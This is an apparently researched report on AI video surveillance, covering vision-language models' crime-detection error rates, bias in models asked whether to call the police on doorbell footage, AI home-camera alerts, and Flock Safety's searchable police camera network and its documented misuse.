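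They checked 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand and found the crime visible in 2,342. These are the results on those frames:

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% |

All four are small models from 2023 to 2025. InstructBLIP caught nearly every crime by answering "yes" to nearly everything.

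A 25% detection rate per frame can still catch many crimes, because a one-minute robbery produces 60 frames and one flag is enough to alert someone. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67% of the 950 crime videos. It did so in 87% of the fight videos but only 23% of the shooting videos, perhaps because a gun is small and a shot is over in an instant. Some of the flags may have fallen on the wrong moment, so these figures may overstate how many crimes the model detected.

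The 6.4% false alarm rate, however, is too high for an ordinary street. Those harmless frames came from videos that also contain a crime, and they often show the same people just before or after the crime. In a test that ran all 13 questions on 50 videos of normal activity, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07% of frames, a rate about 90 times lower. InstructBLIP still flagged 42%.

Wording also affected the answers. When the question asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" a crime, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames. An operator who rewords a question may therefore change the system's error rates without changing the model.

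### Thirteen questions on 1,000 cameras

A false alarm rate of 0.07% sounds negligible. At one frame a second, though, a camera produces 3,600 frames an hour:

$$3{,}600 \times 0.0007 \approx 2.5 \text{ false flags per camera-hour}$$

With all 13 questions instead of one, each camera would produce about 33 false flags an hour, and 1,000 cameras would produce about 33,000 an hour, or nearly 800,000 a day.

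This calculation assumes that the cameras film scenes like those in the 50 normal videos, that the model answers all 13 questions about every frame, and that every flag reaches a person. The first assumption is doubtful, because 50 videos can't cover the rain, darkness and crowds that a city's cameras record. The third makes the total look worse than it needs to, because Qwen2.5-VL's false flags came in clusters. Only about 30 of the 1,950 combinations of video, question and wording produced any flags, and in those the model flagged about 4.5% of the frames on average.

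Software could merge each cluster of flags into a single alert. If the normal videos lasted four minutes each (an invented length), there would be about 0.23 alerts per camera-hour for each question, or 3,000 an hour across the network. If each alert took a minute to check, about 50 people would have to be on duty at all times, compared with 550 to check every flag. Even if the cameras filmed ten crimes an hour and the software caught them all, only about one alert in 300 would be real.

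Extra questions also take computing time. The workstation that could keep up with six cameras answered one question per frame, in about 0.145 seconds. Asking 13 questions separately would take 1.9 seconds per frame, so the workstation couldn't keep up with even one camera, and the network would need about 1,900 such machines. An operator could put all 13 questions into one prompt, but that might change the error rates.

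### The bias toward normality

Qwen2.5-VL's low false alarm rate and many missed crimes may have the same cause. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* that general models are biased toward calling footage normal. Models learn mostly from safe, ordinary scenes and tend to describe crimes as something milder.

The researchers asked the same small model to classify whole UCF-Crime videos as normal or abnormal, and it scored an F1 of 40.3. Having it reason step by step raised that score only to 41.6 and lowered its score for naming the type of crime from 48.3 to 34.4. The researchers suggest that reasoning about the ordinary details of a scene strengthens the model's bias toward classifying videos as normal.

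Their remedy is to build in a bias toward crime. One model, the "witness", answers questions about the video. A second, the "detective", writes follow-up questions, and a third, the "supervisor", selects what to explore next. After this neutral stage, the witness answers a fixed set of questions designed to bring out signs of crime, and the supervisor then classifies the video.

The most successful version raised the detection F1 on UCF-Crime from 40.3 to 52.1, but its score for naming the crime fell from 48.3 to 42.7. On a second, sharper set of videos, both scores rose, detection from 78.9 to 87.8 and naming from 48.1 to 51.9. Picture quality probably mattered more than the modification, since the unmodified model's detection score was almost twice as high on the sharper set. But the two sets contain partly different videos, so quality may not explain the whole gap.

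A bias toward labeling footage as crime works much like lowering the threshold on a narrow detector, so the model should catch more crimes but also flag more harmless scenes. Domingos and colleagues don't report a separate false alarm rate, and F1 can hide a large increase in false alarms. Suppose a test has 100 crime videos and 100 normal ones. A model that flags 25 of the crime videos and none of the normal ones has an F1 of 40. A model that flags 80 of the crime videos and 60 of the normal ones has an F1 of 67. The second model scores higher, but on a street where nearly all footage is normal, it would send its operators an overwhelming number of false alerts.

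The tradeoff makes more sense in retrospective search, where a detective may be willing to look through 60 harmless clips to avoid missing the right one. In live monitoring, the same bias would lead guards to pursue people who had done nothing. One version of the method also puts questions about people's demographics and clothing before the question about crime, so appearance could affect the answer.

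InstructBLIP's results show that not every model is biased toward classifying footage as normal. The bias depends on how developers trained the model, so operators can't assume that a new model will err in the same direction as the old one.

### Newer and larger models

*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar et al., 2026) tested 17 models, some of them much stronger, on footage from fixed cameras in warehouses, on roads and in other shared spaces. One task had 163 yes-or-no questions about whether an event, such as a collision or a safety violation, had happened.

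| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% | 32.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 71.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.0% | 25.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B missed half the real events, which fits the bias toward judging footage normal. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which started from the same base model but had extra training on physical scenes, caught more events and raised more false alarms. The extra training seems to have replaced some missed events with false alarms. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught more events than either model and raised fewer false alarms, so a better model can reduce both kinds of error.

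It also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the body-camera test. Current models can therefore probably do better than the body-camera scores, and Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

The false alarm rates in this test are uncertain because only 59 of the questions described events that hadn't happened. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 23.7% rate comes from 14 mistakes, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 36%. Those 59 events were also realistic for the scene. The model would presumably raise far fewer false alarms on a quiet street, as Qwen2.5-VL did on normal videos.

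Even the strongest models had trouble identifying when events happened. In a separate task, Bhat and colleagues asked models for an event's start and end times and scored the overlap with the real interval out of 100. No model averaged more than 56, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the cheap model in the earlier cost estimates, averaged 24. An investigator who jumped to the times Flash-Lite gave would often find the wrong part of the recording.

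Scores also varied by setting. Cosmos3-Super, a larger open-weight model, correctly answered 76% of multiple-choice questions about warehouses but 55% of those in the "smart spaces" category, where people's activity is least structured and their intentions are hardest to read. Behavior detection in streets and stations involves the same kind of activity.

*Thinking with Cameras* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on crime and accident footage, using 1,000 surveillance camera clips that each showed one of ten types of event. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named the right type in 59.3% of clips and GPT-5.6 Luna in 57.6%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.0%, but after training on 13,133 similar clips it reached 75.6%, higher than both.

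So an operator can get better results from a small specialized model than from a larger general one. But someone first has to collect and label thousands of clips, which is work that general models were supposed to remove. The benefit may also shrink on footage from unfamiliar cameras. The same training raised the score from 41.3 to 47.4 on traffic footage from another dataset, with only the central ninth of the picture visible.

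Methods for finding the abnormal part of a UCF-Crime video have also improved. Dawoud and colleagues report that their method ranks abnormal frames above normal ones 84.3% of the time without special training, and that Holmes-VAU, a model trained for the task, does so 89.0% of the time. These figures can't be compared with VESSI's, because a ranking has no false alarm rate until someone chooses a threshold.

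A model may also notice that something is wrong without knowing who is involved. In *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models recognized between 89% and 98% of videos that contained something abnormal, though a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. No model scored above 50 out of 100 at identifying which person or object was behaving abnormally. A guard who gets an alert with the wrong description could stop the wrong person even when the incident is real.

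*SEEK-VAU* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes three models' descriptions of a video of a supermarket robbery. All three correctly called it a robbery, but one placed it in a jewelry store, another described the cashier as armed, and the third reported an arrest that isn't in the video. A yes-or-no test would have marked all three correct, but a police report based on the second description could have listed the cashier, a victim, as a suspect.

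Their own system reduces such errors by letting the model return to the video before answering. It first views six frames spread across the video, then requests four more at a time from moments that seem important, and checks whether it has enough evidence to answer. It scored 43.7 on a test of how well models pick out the moments that support their answers, compared with 28.1 for the Qwen3-VL model it was built on. It viewed slightly fewer frames on average but used about a third more tokens, because it had to reason about where to look.

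## Asking models whether to call the police on doorbell videos

Even when a scene is described correctly, someone still has to decide what to do about it. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three general models videos from Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and home cameras, and asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Those models are now several generations old.

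### Two questions about 928 videos

The videos came from Neighbors, an app where Ring owners post clips, mostly about crime and safety. The researchers chose clips from 2019 that lasted less than a minute, showed one person and came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York areas. Paid annotators labelled each person's skin tone, gender and activity, and a third decided when two disagreed.

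In 365 of the 928 videos, the annotators saw an actual or attempted theft or break-in. In the other 563, someone came to the door and waited, left, or talked to the resident. The researchers matched each video's approximate location with census data on the neighborhood's racial makeup, median age, income, home ownership and home prices.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave each model up to ten frames from a video and a prompt describing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They then asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" and requested a yes or no with a reason. The prompt didn't mention the location. They ran each question three times per video, for 2,784 runs per model.

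| Question | Model | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a crime happening? | GPT-4 | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| Is there a crime happening? | Gemini | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Is there a crime happening? | Claude | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Should the police be called? | GPT-4 | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Should the police be called? | Gemini | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
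| Should the police be called? | Claude | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini recommended calling the police in 46% of runs, although it never answered that a crime was happening. Claude recommended calling them in 44% of runs but answered that a crime was happening in only 12%.

GPT-4 refused the police question in 81% of runs and the crime question in 28%. Jain and colleagues left its refusals out of their main analysis, partly because an operator could get around them by rewording or repeating the question. Leaving them out makes GPT-4 hard to compare with the other two models, since it answered the police question only 538 times. Of those answers, 20% were "yes".

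### What the researchers mean by norm inconsistency

Jain and colleagues call this pattern "norm inconsistency", which means applying different norms in similar situations. For example, a model may recommend calling the police after answering that no crime is happening, or after giving no clear answer about whether one is. It may also give different recommendations for videos that show similar activities.

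In one video, annotators saw a visitor waiting at a door. When the prompt asked about a crime, GPT-4 answered "no" and described someone "checking or reading some papers". When the prompt asked whether to call the police, it answered "yes" and instead described someone going through what looked like another person's mail. A homeowner who saw only the second answer would have had a reason to call the police based on a false description.

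It isn't always inconsistent to recommend the police when no crime is happening. Someone might reasonably call about a stranger who is looking into parked cars. But the models' recommendations often had little to do with what people were doing, as these shares of "yes" answers to the police question show:

| What annotators saw | Videos | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
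| Waits at the door | 304 | 27% | 46% | 9% |
| Comes to the door and leaves or runs away | 177 | 65% | 35% | 18% |
| Talks to the resident | 82 | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| Theft | 232 | 52% | 44% | 28% |
| Vehicle break-in | 62 | 82% | 42% | 56% |
| Home break-in | 71 | 57% | 59% | 78% |

Gemini recommended the police more often for visitors who left quickly than for people breaking into a home. Some of those visitors ran, which can look suspicious, but that hardly justifies recommending the police more often for them than for burglars. Claude recommended the police slightly more often for people talking to the resident than for thieves. GPT-4's recommendations matched the seriousness of the activity most closely, though its figure for home break-ins comes from only 23 answers.

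Claude's recommendations to call the police were only slightly better than choosing videos at random. Of the videos for which it recommended calling, 41% showed a crime, compared with 39% of all the videos. Of those for which Gemini recommended calling, 49% did.

If one in 1,000 clips from an ordinary front door showed a crime, the same error rates would mean that only about one in 670 of Gemini's recommendations to call the police involved a crime. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary clips, because people tend to post clips that already worried them.

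Whether it was night often mattered more than the activity in the video. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, night raised the chance of a "yes" by 33 percentage points for Claude, 37 for Gemini and 48 for GPT-4.

In MIT EECS's *Study*, a press release about the experiment, Jain suggested that models may be learning only "arbitrary patterns or noise". "Arbitrary" describes the results better than "noise", because the models mostly repeated their own answers. Across the three runs of the police question, answers about the same video differed in about 10% of cases for Gemini, 5% for Claude and under 1% for GPT-4. But Gemini and Claude gave different answers on 65% of videos, so a company that switched its cameras from one model to the other could change which visitors the software recommended calling the police about.

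The factors the researchers measured explained 37% of the variation in GPT-4's answers, 25% in Gemini's and only 10% in Claude's. Some of the rest may have come from things they didn't label, such as clothing, tools and facial expressions.

### Skin tone and neighborhood

The researchers found no evidence that any model recommended calling the police more often for people with dark skin. After adjustment, the rate of "yes" answers for people with dark skin was 1 point lower for GPT-4, 6 points lower for Gemini and 4 points higher for Claude, and only Gemini's difference was statistically significant. Gemini gave ambiguous answers more often for people with dark skin, which helps explain why it answered "yes" less often.

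The researchers did find that GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighborhoods with a larger share of white residents. They used a linear regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. The coefficient for the share of white residents was −0.31 for GPT-4 and −0.16 for Gemini. GPT-4 would therefore recommend calling the police about 16 percentage points less often in a neighborhood that is 80% white than in an otherwise similar one that is 30% white, and Gemini about 8 points less often. Claude's coefficient, −0.09, wasn't statistically significant.

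The unadjusted rates differ much less. Gemini recommended calling the police in 47% of runs on videos from majority-white neighborhoods and 45% of runs on videos from other neighborhoods. Claude's rates were 44% and 45%. Only GPT-4's rates differed noticeably, at 17% and 25%, and its regression used just 257 videos because it refused so often.

When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 65% of the time in majority-white neighborhoods and 52% of the time in minority neighborhoods. This could leave crime victims in minority neighborhoods with less help, a different harm from treating innocent visitors there as suspects. The evidence that the models are more suspicious in minority neighborhoods is therefore weaker than it appears from the regression alone. For Gemini, it depends on statistical adjustments, and for GPT-4, it depends on a small set of answers.

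### How a model could pick up the neighborhood from a picture

Since the prompts gave no location, the association must have come from the frames. A doorbell camera can show whether a building is a house or an apartment block, how close it stands to the street, and whether there are lawns, security bars or expensive cars. These features vary with a neighborhood's wealth and racial makeup. The census data covered income and home prices for the whole area, but included nothing about the particular house in the picture.

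The visitors may also have differed between neighborhoods. GPT-4 used phrases such as "high visibility vest" and "handheld device" more often for videos from majority-white neighborhoods. If more of those videos showed delivery workers in uniform, GPT-4 may have been responding to useful evidence that the researchers hadn't labelled. But some of Gemini's characteristic phrases for minority neighborhoods, such as "casing the property", are guesses about intent.

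Researchers could separate these explanations by placing the same visitor in front of different houses. Jain and colleagues doubt that anyone could change only how white a neighborhood looks, because the visual details that suggest this would also affect other parts of the model's judgment.

*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) provides indirect evidence by adding racial or ethnic identities to prompts and comparing how often four models, including GPT-5.1, rated the same street images unsafe. Black and Native American identities generally raised the rate most, while a white identity changed it by only about −2 to +3 points. Newer models can therefore link race with danger in a street scene, but because the prompt supplied the race, the test doesn't show that they infer it from the buildings.

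### Limits of the Ring sample

Ring owners chose which videos to post, so the sample reflects what they found suspicious. Earlier research found that Neighbors users disproportionately portrayed people of color as criminals. If owners posted harmless visits by dark-skinned people more readily than harmless visits by others, the two groups of videos would differ in ways that the labels might not capture. The researchers also hand-picked videos of dark-skinned people, which made up 15% of the final sample, because random selection had found too few.

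The crime labels are uncertain too. Annotators could see someone trying a door but couldn't check whether that person lived there. Nobody asked people whether they would call the police about the same videos, so the experiment can't show whether the models did worse than people would. Jain and colleagues doubted that residents would call about harmless visits as often as Gemini and Claude recommended.

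### Bias that appears only in descriptions

A model can treat people equally when it answers yes-or-no questions but still describe them differently. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested this with AI-generated pictures. Each scene had four nearly identical versions, one each of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten scenes could suggest a crime. For example, a person opening a window might be a homeowner or a burglar.

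Four research models from 2023 were asked to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation. None showed a statistically significant difference between Black and white people, although each model gave only 60 answers per group.

The researchers then asked the models for descriptions, stories and other free text about the same pictures. They found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes. In the scene with a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. One model, mPLUG-Owl, described a gun that wasn't there in pictures of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask.

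The pattern wasn't uniform, since with the ski mask, another model described only the white man as a criminal. Ten scenes are too few to estimate how often such errors happen, and some of the prompts asked for fiction. Still, an invented gun in a camera's description could be far more dangerous than a wrong answer about someone's occupation, because police could respond to it as they did to the reported weapon at Kenwood High.

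### Do newer models do better?

No one appears to have repeated the Ring experiment with newer models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses GPT-4's answers about the waiting visitor as its example of norm inconsistency. More recent studies test parts of the problem, but not whether models decide to call the police based on a doorbell video.

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 cropped photographs of faces. Nine multiple-choice questions concerned policing and the law, including whether the person looked suspicious or posed a security threat. The right answer to eight of the nine was "Cannot tell", because a face doesn't provide enough information to answer them.

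GPT-5.2 answered these nine questions correctly 86% of the time, while Llama 3.2 Vision scored 7%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 83%, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, scored 46%. The rate of unfavorable answers differed by an average of 2.1 points between racial groups. But a small racial gap is not enough, because a model that calls nearly everyone suspicious can also have one. The photographs showed no behavior, so they are a better test of whether models judge people by their faces than of how they judge what people do.

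Newer software can still show strong racial bias when a user asks it to find someone. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT, which highlights the part of a picture that best matches a phrase. Each set of images had four artificial portraits that differed only in race. SteerViT selected the Black person 33 percentage points more often when the phrase was "the suspicious person" than when it was "the person".

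The effect was much smaller in real photographs, where searches for crime words returned a Black person 2.6 points more often than searches for occupation words did. Four other models, including Qwen2.5-VL, showed no link between crime words and Black people, so the bias isn't an inevitable result of searching pictures with language.

SteerViT also has to divide a fixed total of attention across the picture, so it highlights someone even if nothing in the picture identifies a suspicious person. The researchers added an option to select nobody and trained the software to use it. It then selected nobody for 99.8% of the sensitive words used in training, but for only 62% of sensitive words it hadn't trained on. Similarly, if a search tool always returns the closest match, a guard who searched for "suspicious person" could get pictures of people even if nobody had done anything wrong.

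The effect of race can also vary by situation. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven language models on transcripts of emergency calls, with or without a statement that the suspect was a Black man. In three of the five scenarios, the statement had no overall effect. In English, it made the models' responses somewhat stronger for a drunk man outside a bar, but weaker for a man following someone home. The models were given only text, so the results don't show how models would interpret the same events on video.

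### Model-written alerts reach homes

Ring announced Video Descriptions in June 2025, initially as a test version for subscribers in the United States and Canada (Android Authority, 2025), and has since expanded it to other regions. Owners can now get a sentence such as "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway" instead of a basic motion alert. Amazon (2025) gave that example at the launch.

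A Ring video description is much more useful than "motion detected", and it doesn't advise the owner to call the police. The Ring experiment asked models whether to call the police, so it doesn't measure how often Video Descriptions would mislead an owner. But the word "peering" already suggests something suspicious, while "looking" might not. Ring keeps the descriptions short and covers only the main subject, leaving little room for details that could explain what someone is doing. According to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, owners who share a video also share its description, so the recipient may read the model's interpretation before watching the clip.

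Ring is also testing alerts for unusual events. Amazon said in 2025 that its planned version would learn a home's routines and notify owners only when something differed from them. This could spare owners many useless notifications. But like older software trained on normal footage, it could flag a new babysitter and ignore a thief who arrived at the same time as the daily mail.

Google has used Gemini to add similar features to its Nest cameras. *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* gives the example of replacing "animal detected" with "the dog is digging in the garden". Owners can also get a daily summary, called Home Brief, and search their recordings in ordinary language.

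Reviewers and customers have reported home camera systems detecting people who weren't there. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* described Gemini mistaking dogs and empty rooms for people. After a few such alerts, the reviewer expected to ignore even a correct one. Android Authority reported that one customer's Home Brief had described people in a house that had been empty all day. Another customer said an indoor camera had mistaken a passing car's headlights for someone moving in the room.

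The Verge's *Gemini for Home Google Nest camera hands on* found the live alerts mostly accurate. But Gemini called a dog a fox, and while a package sat on the doorstep awaiting pickup, it described everyone who approached as delivering one. An owner could therefore get a delivery alert while someone was stealing a package. When the reviewer brandished a knife at the camera, Gemini's description didn't call it a knife. That resembles the bias toward normality that Domingos and colleagues found, though a single test can't show whether the model failed to recognize the knife or described it cautiously.

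We can't calculate an error rate from these reports because nobody counted all the correct alerts, but they show that home cameras can produce both false alarms and false reassurance. In a reply to Ars Technica that addressed the settings rather than the errors, a Google spokesperson said owners could turn off alerts about people, but couldn't turn off the AI description and keep the basic notification. An owner who found the descriptions unreliable would have to accept them or lose alerts that might matter.

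Arlo, another camera maker, has added alerts for break-ins (Morgan, 2026, *Arlo’s new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*). Such an alert comes much closer to recommending a call to the police than a description of someone at a door does. It also requires the software to distinguish a burglar from a resident who has forgotten their keys, which may be impossible from the picture alone.

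Other apps let property owners watch people they already know. *Ring's Little-Known AI Apps Let Landlords Monitor Tenants, Count Guests* (Puri, 2026) describes third-party software for Ring cameras that counts guests and flags possible violations of house rules. A landlord could use a wrong count against a tenant without ever calling the police.

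## Flock Safety and plain-language search of American cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells cameras to police, already had its own national network when Ring agreed in October 2025 to connect its system for requesting homeowners' videos with Flock. Ring dropped the deal in February 2026, after its Super Bowl commercial made people fear that face recognition would come next.

*Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), written for the CNIL's research unit, describes the failed deal and the growth of the network. Garrett Langley, now the chief executive, started Flock in 2017 with two friends from Georgia Tech. Thieves kept breaking into cars near his home, and police had told him they could do nothing without the thieves' plate numbers. The first camera was a solar-powered phone on a lamppost. Flock sold cameras to residential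 communities and, from 2020, to police. By September 2026 it had about 120,000 cameras, in every state except Alaska, and contracts with 7,000 police departments, about 40% of the country's total.

Most of these cameras are automated license plate readers, which photograph every passing car. Software reads the plate and records the car's make, color and details such as dents or bumper stickers, along with the time and place. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports about 20 billion scans a month, or roughly 5,500 a day per camera.

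### How one search reaches thousands of towns

Police can search the records for a car that has already passed, or put a plate on a watch list and get an alert when a camera next photographs it. Each agency decides who else may search its data. Flock encourages agencies to share widely, and EFF found that police commonly search thousands of networks nationwide even when they have no reason to think the car has left the area.

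Sharing camera data makes the network much more useful, since car thieves cross city and state lines. It also weakens local control. A town council can vote for a dozen cameras to find stolen cars, but once the town shares its data, officers from other agencies can search for its residents for reasons the council never considered.

Cities don't always know who has access to their data. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed in August 2026 that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data, and the city shut down and covered its cameras, according to *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The Institute for Justice, the law firm that maintains the list, is suing two cities over plate readers.

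### Searching for people by description

Flock's FreeForm search doesn't require a plate number. An officer types a description, and the software returns matching images or video. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* page quotes a user who said it could cut 6,000 possible cars down to three.

Police also use FreeForm to find people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of such searches, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, searching for anything that passes through the picture requires a full video camera, which Flock also sells.

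The same software offers live monitoring. An officer can mark part of a city and have the software watch the video cameras there until someone appears who fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs".

Police have also used the network to investigate behavior. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reports that they used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The article uses the figure 1,200 for logs in one place and for cameras in another, so the scale is unclear. These searches don't prove that Flock's software can recognize loitering, because a label in a log may be the officer's reason for searching rather than the text the software compared with the footage.

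Flock's control-room software combines video from police cameras with video from private cameras by any manufacturer, so Flock doesn't need to own every camera it searches. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a training session in which the presenter's dashboard showed a protest, with video from outdoor cameras and from inside businesses and government buildings.

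Flock also sells drones that launch when a 911 call arrives and can follow a person or car at up to 60 miles per hour, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. A police department with all of these products could use a description to find someone on a shop's camera and then follow them with a drone.

### Treating patterns of movement as suspicious

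In February 2025 Flock announced Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" appear in several states. Flock also offers a search for cars that often travel together. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objected that police were now using the cameras to generate suspicion, not only to look up cars they already suspected. He asked whether criminals have any pattern of movement that a much larger number of innocent people don't share.

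A newer tool, OS Investigate, goes further by letting officers search for behavior. WIRED reporters reconstructed its interface from code in Flock's login pages and found 69 prewritten prompts that officers can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that 14 of them require no plate, name or physical description. An officer supplies a place, a time period and a behavior, and the tool returns people or vehicles that match. One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days.

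Suppose 2,000 cars in a town fit that pattern, and four of them belong to a shoplifting gang. Even if the software identified all 2,000 correctly, only one match in 500 would lead to a thief. Better cameras or a better model wouldn't help, because the other 1,996 drivers did visit three shops.

OS Investigate can also attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate, so an officer could go from a shopping pattern to a list of names.

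Some of these searches could help an investigation. Another prompt looks for likely witnesses by finding the cars seen most often in a neighborhood. After a shooting, that could save detectives days of knocking on doors, but the prompt doesn't require a shooting or any other crime. Flock told WIRED that it was testing the tool with a small group of police partners and might change it before a wider release. It didn't dispute the features WIRED described.

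### What is known about the models and filters

The plate reader is the best documented part of the system. Langley (2026) says in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Flock trains its models on plates from all 50 states, retrains them weekly and doesn't alert officers based on low-confidence readings. He reports fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts.

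That figure includes only mistakes that someone noticed and reported, so the true error rate could be much higher. It may also leave out cases where the camera read the plate correctly but the watch list was wrong. In Brookfield, Wisconsin, officers with guns drawn pulled over an innocent person because of an alert for a vehicle that should not have been in the system. Langley says an officer must always confirm the plate before a stop, but that check wouldn't catch an error in the watch list.

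Much less is known about plain-language search. Langley's statement gives no error rate for it. WIRED's reporters could see prompts and search forms, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. TechRadar found warnings that the AI can make mistakes, but no real way for an officer to judge how often it does.

Flock blocks some FreeForm search terms, including those related to race, ethnicity and religion. Yet 404 Media found searches that mentioned a person's race or signs of political affiliation. Flock may have added the blocks later, or they may miss some wordings. An officer could also search for a headscarf or a flag, unless Flock blocks those words too.

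Flock separately screens the reasons officers give for a search. In June 2025 it introduced a filter meant to block searches made for impermissible reasons, such as abortion-related searches of cameras in Illinois. Officers soon found that the filter accepted entries such as "investigation" and "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026).

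In December 2025, Flock made officers choose an offense from a menu, as Colwell told its California customers in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The menu prevents nonsense answers and makes the logs easier to analyze, but it also shows an officer with an improper purpose which answers the system will accept.

### What the searches were for

Local police have used Flock to help with immigration enforcement where state law forbids it. BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* reports that Flock's National Lookup tool let officers elsewhere run immigration searches that got around state restrictions.

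The logs don't always show what such a search reached. A drug task force in Brookfield, Missouri, a town of about 4,000 people, ran an "ICE detainer" search. The log recorded it as covering 257,806 cameras, more than twice the number of plate readers Flock says it has. *The 250,000+ Camera "City-Wide" Network*, an article by Van Pelt on the activist site HaveIBeenFlocked, blames a bug. Flock says nobody accessed any data. If so, the log overstated what happened, but an outsider can't tell from the log alone.

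In the best-known case, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had taken an abortion pill. Langley has said her family feared for her life. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* found no mention of the family's fears in the police reports. The reports describe a complaint from her partner, whom 404 Media calls abusive, and a discussion with the district attorney's office about charges, which Texas law didn't allow.

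However, the officer who ran the search wrote about fearing that the partner had hurt her, which supports part of Langley's account. The officer may have wanted to protect her while colleagues considered whether to charge her, and a search tool returns the same results for either purpose.

Police have also searched for protesters. EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of the searches related to protests, including the nationwide No Kings demonstrations. More than 50 agencies, including the Border Patrol, ran such searches, according to 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country*. Tulsa Flyer (2026) counted at least 38 by Tulsa's police in 2025. EFF found that Delaware State Police ran nine searches related to an animal-rights group in March 2025.

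If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, protest searches made up less than 0.01% of the total. Some may have concerned real crimes at a protest. But EFF could identify protest searches only from what officers wrote down, so the true number is probably higher.

According to EFF, officers at more than 80 agencies used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in the reasons they recorded for hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025, often without mentioning any suspected crime. Flock has since added its offense menu, which would make such reasons harder to enter but also harder to discover.

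### Officers who searched for people they knew

The most common documented misuse is officers using the cameras for personal reasons. A Washington Post investigation that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026) found that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it. Flock cameras were involved in 46 of those cases. In 26 of the 50 cases, investigators and prosecutors said officers had spied on people such as wives, girlfriends and exes, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Rogue Police Officers Have Turned Flock's Nationwide Camera Network Into a Stalking Tool*.

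An officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up an ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in the summer of 2024, and her parents' plates dozens of times, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew, and faces 100 felony counts.

By early September 2026 the Institute for Justice had listed 197 incidents, though its list also includes wrongful stops, mistakes by cities and incidents involving other companies' cameras. In December 2026 it added the case of a police lieutenant in Sharonville, Ohio, who admitted searching for an acquaintance 29 times.

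### Does Flock help solve a million crimes a year?

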